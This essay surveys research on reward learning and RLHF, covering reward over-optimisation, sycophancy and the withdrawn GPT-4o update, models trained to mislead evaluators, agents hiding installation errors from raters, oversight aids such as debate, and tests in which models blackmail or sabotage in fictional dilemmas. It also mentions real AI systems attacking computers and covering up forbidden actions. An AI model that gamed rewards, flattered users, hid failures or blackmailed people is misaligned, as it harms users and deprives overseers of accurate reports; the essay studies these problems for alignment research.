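In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an argument much like Karpathy's about tasks that models can practise. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can cheaply run a great many attempts from the same starting point.

Programming is well suited to learning from repeated attempts because a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have an agent attempt the same feature in each copy. Identical starting points also help with credit assignment, as Patel explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the cause must be something the agent did differently.

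Patel's main evidence is that agents were slow to learn to use ordinary websites. Ordering something takes a person a few minutes, and checking whether the order went through is easy. But a shop will block a thousand agents that repeatedly try its checkout, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of work. Starting a business, winning a court case and running an election campaign are much harder to practice, because each attempt takes months or years and nobody can return the world to its starting point.

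This argument depends on current models needing far more practice than people do, and it relies heavily on one example. Patel mentions other possible reasons for slow progress on websites, including a shortage of good training data with images and the large amount of memory video requires. Mathematics and programming can't settle the question, because their results are easy to check and attempts are easy to repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration concentrated in those two areas and attributed it to how easily results can be checked.

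Task length explains some of the evidence. Models generally do worse on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but the relationship is loose. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, though it rose fairly steadily with length outside that range.

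Across different kinds of work, the resources a trial requires are a better guide than a task's length to how hard the task is to learn. They explain why ordering a parcel was hard to learn and why a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades may not be. They also explain a difference within mathematics that length can't. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon approached the same problem with ideas that became group theory. A program could check Abel's proof quickly, but learning that group theory was valuable took about a century and depended on later developments in physics and cryptography.

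Neither explanation accounts for everything. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with how AI performs on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Much of that work is presumably software and research, where trials can take few resources. Real work is also less clearly defined than a test and relies on knowledge a newcomer wouldn't have. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on overall quality and not only on what a program could check.

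Patel has since become more optimistic about AI research in particular. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This fits the earlier argument, because an experiment can often show whether a new method makes training more efficient. Patel still thinks models' limited ability to learn on the job holds them back in other work.

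A model can practise in a simulation, which Patel calls dreaming, to reduce its need for real trials. EfficientZero, an earlier system, could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it also practised many imagined moves for every real one. A pension assistant could similarly practise on a million simulated retirements, which would remove the wait for real outcomes and provide enough attempts to tell good decisions from lucky ones. But the assistant would also learn any errors in the simulator's predictions about the next twenty years, and a pension firm has no quick way to find them.

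## What is learned when people approve of the wrong thing?

Suppose the assistant writes a saver a letter saying their pension will comfortably last until they are 95, and the saver gives the letter top marks. If the saver had seen the calculations, they might have noticed that the projection leaves out fund charges and marked the letter down. Even a saver who understood every figure might approve of a plan that lets them spend too much at 65 and run short at 85.

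RLHF trains on the approval raters actually give, which can differ from the approval they would give if they knew everything relevant. Both can differ from what benefits the user.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. The trained policy instead put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. Some attempts presumably happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position, raters preferred them, and training made them more common. This required no plan to deceive. Anyone who saw these attempts from the side would have rejected them. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

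### Where true quality peaks

The reward model adds errors of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training raises the score it gives. The experiment needed too many judgements to collect from people, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the smaller models' scores and the gold score they were meant to predict.

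The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift used in the RLHF penalty. A larger α makes quality improve faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5, values chosen for convenience, not measured by Gao and colleagues.

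| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

Quality peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. That happens when log d = α/β − 1, which is 1 in this example, so the peak is at d = 2.72. By d = 7.39, training has undone all the improvement. A developer who watches only the learned reward sees no sign of the decline.

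Larger reward models had a smaller β. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move to a d of 4.48 and the best gain would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. In these experiments the drift penalty worked like stopping early, and for any given amount of drift the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues expect fresh comparisons to help more, because a new reward model can learn from the policy's latest answers. But their curves cover only the difference between a learned reward and approval. They say their main limitation is leaving out the difference between approval and what people really want, and they cite the simulated hand. More comparisons wouldn't have corrected that mistake, because the raters would have been looking through the same camera.

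### What later work has changed

The same rise and fall appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that over-optimisation also occurs when a system generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

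Even when answers are marked against written criteria, a model can learn to satisfy its judge without giving better answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini marking the answers. During training, both that judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak.

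To reduce the problem, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. The science score then ended near 53% instead of 46%. The peak score barely changed, so a developer who could already stop training at the peak would gain little.

A faulty reward model doesn't always make a policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which is harmless. Errors are dangerous when they favour something a policy can easily produce more of. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

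More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people and didn't train policies by reinforcement learning.

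### Telling people what they want to hear

One easy way to win approval is to agree with the reader. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, an assistant might give up a correct answer when the user asked "are you sure?" The researchers traced this behaviour to preference data by analysing comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

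Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose two letters are equally good, but one agrees with the saver and raters pick it 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score that letter about 0.2 higher. With a weight of 0.05 on the drift penalty, RLHF's ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing the agreeable letter rather than the other by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55. If the starting model wrote each equally often, the ideal policy would agree with the saver 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect and proposes subtracting a penalty for unwarranted agreement from the reward.

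In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it. Users had complained that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. Lambert cites a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also admitted that it hadn't tested adequately for sycophancy and had released the update despite some testers' concerns.

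By this account, the problem came from users' ratings, not from the signal OpenAI already relied on. That is plausible, because a paid rater can follow instructions to mark flattery down, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may have just been flattered. A pension firm that trained its assistant on savers' satisfaction scores would run the same risk.

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they test for it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. On BrokenMath, a test that uses plausible but false mathematical statements, the best model originally tested was sycophantic in 29% of cases. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2026 that adapting an assistant to its user can make it more sycophantic about personal matters. These results are hard to compare.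 Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts in 2026 and found broad agreement that sycophancy is serious but disagreement about which behaviours count.

Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington published a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user could spiral into false beliefs while talking to a sufficiently sycophantic assistant. Warning the user in advance didn't eliminate the effect.

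### Can RLHF teach a model to mislead?

Raters can learn to recognise flattery, but they may not notice a well-argued mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

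After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the outputs were hardly more correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task and reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
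| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the reward came from a model trained on similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. For programming, Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were also harder to read. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

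Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

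Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two training set-ups, although they found cut-off instructions in about a third of the programming problems too.

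Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with little time can't check long texts either. That fairly describes a saver reading a twenty-year forecast. But their paper presented the experiment as standard RLHF and didn't mention the missing text, so its percentages are poor estimates of the effects of standard training. The corrected experiment suggests that a model can learn to give correct answers when the reward model has the information needed to check them. When neither model has that information, training can reward little except persuasiveness.

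### When raters see only part of what happened

Agents often do much of their work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If it does and the installation fails, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

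For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user discovers it later. Half of all attempts succeed. A rater who sees a log with no message thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values the log at 0.2 × −10, or −2.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value as the rater sees it |
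|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 4 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy leads the rater to overestimate its value. If the rater suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, showing errors would look better than hiding them, and the incentive to hide them would disappear.

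But raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who assumes that no message means no work was done will favour an assistant that fills the log with details the user doesn't want. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

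They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater and RLHF has unlimited comparisons, any policy it prefers to a truly best one, without being truly best itself, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More comparisons can't solve the problem, because the rater would still be missing the same information.

A learning algorithm could account for the missing information if it knew what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. The adjusted algorithm chose the right action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs can leave some preferences unclear. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so comparing logs can't show how differently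 the user values these two cases.

### Helping people judge

The white lines in the grasping experiment corrected the raters' mistake by letting them see what they had missed. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a more general way to help raters, called recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate harder work. For a pension letter, one assistant could recalculate the projection and another could look for missing charges. People might be able to train each assistant with ordinary RLHF because its work is easier to judge than the whole letter. But an assistant's mistakes can affect every judgement that relies on it.

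Splitting up a task can also make the work easier to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries until one covered the whole book. Raters could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read the books thought about 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones. Many of the others read like lists of events. Raters who check one passage at a time can catch a wrong detail, but they may not notice that the book's main theme is missing.

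Critiques written by models have helped people find mistakes that a reader can confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. Some of the summaries had been written by people to mislead readers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that model critics found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

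Debate has produced some of the largest improvements. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories, taken from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the stories, but they could see which quotations really came from them. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where models were the judges, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

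*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, studied people checking facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence helped them better judge when to trust it.

Helping people judge has so far worked most clearly for preferences about accuracy, where a helper can point to a line in a story, a bug in a program or the distance between a hand and a ball. Most of these trials show that people judge better with help, but not that a policy trained on their judgements improves. Most tests of such aids also haven't used especially misleading errors, as Wen and colleagues point out.

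There is much less evidence that this kind of help works for taste or distant consequences. A helper could show the saver that a projection leaves out fund charges, and the saver could check. The helper could also argue that spending less at 65 will make the saver happier at 85, but the saver couldn't similarly check that before approving the letter.

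## Can these methods learn moral and political values?

Training can teach a model values that nearly everyone shares, such as not blackmailing people. On other questions, such as whether a pension fund should hold tobacco shares, raters can disagree even when they know every relevant fact. When values conflict, a single reward has to favour some people's values over others', and standard training does this by a rule that nobody chose.

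### What raters disagree about

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, but seldom over moral questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

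The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Layout, technical depth and taste in writing also contributed. About a fifth of the disputes arose because the request was unclear. For example, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other displayed a command prompt. Mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

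None of the categories is specifically for moral disagreement. The closest is disagreement about safety, such as when one answer rejects physically disciplining a pet and the other lists acceptable ways to do it. This affected 16% of the disputed pairs in the MultiPref sample, which would be about 6% of all pairs, and none of those in HelpSteer2. Even these disputes were often about how to refuse, since raters in MultiPref disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse.

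These figures are low partly because most requests to chatbots don't raise a moral question. The PRISM dataset (2024) includes many that do. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and talked to 21 language models. The researchers asked them to discuss their values or controversial subjects in some of the conversations.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested a popular but small reward model on 25 pairs of answers from PRISM. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with their estimates. The correlation was 0.73 on datasets the model had trained on, but only 0.25 on another unfamiliar dataset that isn't especially about values, so the PRISM result may have little to do with morals. The correlation varied more clearly with the type of question, from 0.80 for questions with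 one right answer to 0.57 for those with several.

Researchers at Meta found in 2025 that the usual comparisons between model answers can hide differences in values. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If a rater sees two letters that both recommend selling tobacco shares, the rater's choice can't show a preference for keeping them. The researchers deliberately made the candidate answers differ in their own dataset, Community Alignment, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

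### What one reward does to a divided public

An ideal reward model would give similar scores to two answers when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between scores identified these disputed pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models trained on the two datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every rater's judgement instead of the majority's made no real difference.

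Language models acting as judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who relied on that judge would record one side of a dispute about values as better quality.

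Suppose a reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of three letters about a fund's tobacco shares. In letter A, the fund sells the shares. In letter B, it keeps them but uses its votes to press the companies to change. In letter C, it keeps them and does nothing. 55% of the raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45% prefer B to C and C to A, so they rank selling last.

| Letter | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
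|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sell | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: keep and press for change | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: keep and do nothing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of raters prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But if raters judge every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model scores B highest, with best-fit scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. From those scores, the model predicts that 63% of raters will choose B over A, but only 45% do.

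This happens because the scores stop changing only when each letter's average predicted win rate equals its real average, shown in the last column. A letter with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the letters in the same order as that column.

Voting theorists call this way of ranking options the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward always ranks options this way when comparisons are unlimited and cover all pairs equally.

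B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. But the result depends on details that look purely technical. If raters never see letter C, A wins with 55%. If they see all three letters, A comes first only when they compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Whoever decides which answers to compare may therefore be settling a political question without knowing it.

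Raters who work this out have a reason to lie. If 36 of the 55 raters who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 54.5% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF shares this weakness with elections that use the Borda count, where it has long been known.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer ones. Suppose 80 well-off students each lose one point in wasted time by reading about it, and 20 poorer students each gain 20 points. The average student gains 3.2 points, but 80% of raters choose the answer without the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

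Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that people's comparisons of answers don't always contain enough information to rank those answers by average benefit, so a better algorithm can't fully solve the problem. They also don't think that giving more weight to strong feelings is always better, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

Ordinary disagreement does much less harm. If raters' opinions differ from the average only by random amounts, and the randomness is similar for every answer, a Bradley-Terry reward normally ranks answers by average benefit. This may be true of raters who disagree about whether a letter is too long, but not of the raters of the tobacco letters, because they fall into two groups with opposite views of A.

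### Remedies, and who decides in each

One remedy is to predict a spread of opinions about each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give every answer an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger when people disagree more. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A's average is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both standard deviations are 2, only about 64% should.

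They tested this idea on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the data given to the reward model didn't show which instructions applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of possible scores for each answer did no better when it ranked answers by their average scores. But when it ranked them by the score each had a 99% chance of beating, it put the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. With this second ranking, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

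With this remedy, the developer decides how pessimistic to be. Ranking each answer by something close to its lowest rating gives a small group with strong objections something close to a veto. Most people would accept that veto for instructions on making a weapon, but it could also stop a model from giving an accurate answer about evolution because a few raters hate the answer.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by taking into account how strongly each rater preferred an answer. Their models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying disputed pairs, which is better than guessing but not good enough to rely on for any one pair. The models lost little or no accuracy in predicting choices. The method also needs every rater's individual judgement, and the published versions of both datasets originally contained only combined judgements.

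A developer could instead fit a separate reward for each group or each person. Savers who want the fund to sell its tobacco shares would then get different letters from savers who don't. Someone still has to choose the groups, and within each group the reward again follows the Borda count. A reward for each person follows that person's own choices, but one person supplies very little data. Detecting that a saver leans 55 to 45 on some kind of question takes about 400 comparisons from that saver alone. Systems can reduce this number by borrowing data from people with similar tastes, but Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on such systems relied on simulated disagreements.

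Reward models also often fail to favour the style a user has explicitly asked for, so they may not handle a user's values well either. A reward fitted to one saver's approval will encourage the assistant to tell that saver what they want to hear. More basically, personal rewards let the assistant write each saver a different letter, but all the savers share one fund. They still need a single decision on whether it holds tobacco shares.

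Written principles make the choice of values explicit. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The company chooses the principles, but credits contributions from staff, outsiders and several Claude models. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. The organisers still decided whom to ask and how to combine the votes.

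Publishing the principles lets outsiders tell whether a developer intended a model's bad behaviour or failed to train it away, as a discussion published by Lawfare explains. But the principles still need interpreting. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. A standard such as honesty can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but the model, or whoever marks its answers, has to decide what honesty requires.

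An assistant can also follow a principle of not taking sides. The pension assistant might explain the three policies and ask what the saver thinks, which both groups of raters could accept. Current tests may discourage such questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge gave answers to unclear requests an average of 6.94 out of 10 when they asked the user for clarification, and 8.48 when they covered several interpretations. Those requests weren't about morals, but an assistant trained on such scores would learn to ask less often.

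### Do taught values carry over to new situations?

Nobody can write training examples for every moral choice a model will face, so principles help only if the model applies them in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of it, each on different data, and ran the dilemmas again.

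| What the extra training contained | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

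In the most effective data, the assistant gave careful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model faced no dilemma itself, and this data contained far less text than the examples that resembled the test.

The more important difference appeared on a separate automated audit of many kinds of behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

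Training worked much better when the advice closely followed the principles. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before training. This fits their view that models learn more from the reasons given for an action than from the action alone. Rewriting presumably improved the advice in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

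They also trained models on documents that discussed the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Training on a large, carefully chosen set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. A model may learn the principles well without fully applying them to itself.

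OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less encouraging. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in difficult situations and another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

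The copies differed in the expected way on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In most conversation tests, the copy trained on good examples did no better than the one trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests this may be because reading either kind of example makes AI misbehaviour more prominent for the model.

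The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's blackmail test was one of two exceptions in conversation, and there the copy trained on good examples did behave better, as one would expect from Anthropic's work. OpenAI's documents described AIs making particular choices, while many of Anthropic's set out a whole character and the principles behind it. OpenAI also deliberately left out the safety training that Anthropic combined with its documents. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) reports that alignment training carries over better when a model has first been taught its written principles. Documents about good behaviour may therefore help later training more than they change behaviour by themselves.

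These successful experiments haven't solved the problem. Lindsey (2026), writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is one team's assessment and not an experiment, but it draws on newer models and real incidents, while Kutasov and colleagues tested older models in invented scenes. Their results show that values can carry over when developers choose the data well, but not that this usually happens.

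Nearly all these tests also concern conduct that almost everyone condemns. A model that avoids blackmailing an engineer has learned to apply a shared value in a new situation. We can infer little from that about how it would handle a disputed question, such as whether pension funds should sell tobacco shares. On disputed questions, training that generalizes well could even make things worse for people who disagree with the view the model learned. A model that learns from a few examples to favor selling tobacco shares may apply the same view to alcohol, arms and oil, even though nobody asked the raters about those.

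### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Some critics think the whole approach rests on a mistaken assumption. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that people's preferences are a poor stand-in for their values.

Moral and political values are hard to learn partly because a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Two raters comparing letters from an investment fund may both choose the one that says the fund will sell its tobacco shares, one because they think the industry is wrong and the other because they expect the shares to fall. Their choices produce identical comparison data. If the shares start to do well, the second rater will change sides and the first won't, but a reward model fitted to their choices can't predict this. Inferring values from people's actions has the same problem, because many motives can lead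 to the same action.

Some values may not fit on a single scale. Suppose a saver can't decide between a fund without tobacco shares and one that would pay £500 a year more. If the saver valued the two equally, an extra £1 a year would settle it, but most people in that position would still be undecided if the difference were £501. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't represent someone who finds two options hard to compare rather than equal.

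Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences may be unacceptable. Raters may prefer answers that flatter them or insult a minority. A theory that covers only how to satisfy preferences gives no basis for deciding which ones an assistant should refuse to satisfy. They propose training an assistant to meet standards that are appropriate to its role and negotiated by the people affected. For example, a pension adviser should give savers an honest forecast even if they would prefer a cheerful one.

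Defenders of preference learning can accept most of this criticism and keep the method. They can treat choices as evidence about values without claiming that the choices themselves are what matters. Raters can compare reasons and principles as well as finished letters, and the data can record that someone found two options impossible to rank. Padmakumar and colleagues add that training on people's choices has been surprisingly effective at making models friendly and helpful.

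Role standards don't avoid disagreement either. People who agree that an adviser should act in savers' interests may disagree about whether those interests include a clear conscience about investing in tobacco. Somebody has to judge whether a particular letter meets the standard, and asking people to compare letters is one of the least expensive ways to find out what they think. The negotiation would also need a way to combine conflicting views, and every voting rule has weaknesses.

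This reply works as a defence of comparisons, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an assistant should aim to produce whatever raters like. A rater asked "Which letter do you prefer?" may choose the cheerful forecast, but might choose the honest one if asked "Which letter should a good adviser send?" A reward model can learn from the answers to either question, and whoever writes the raters' instructions chooses which one to ask.
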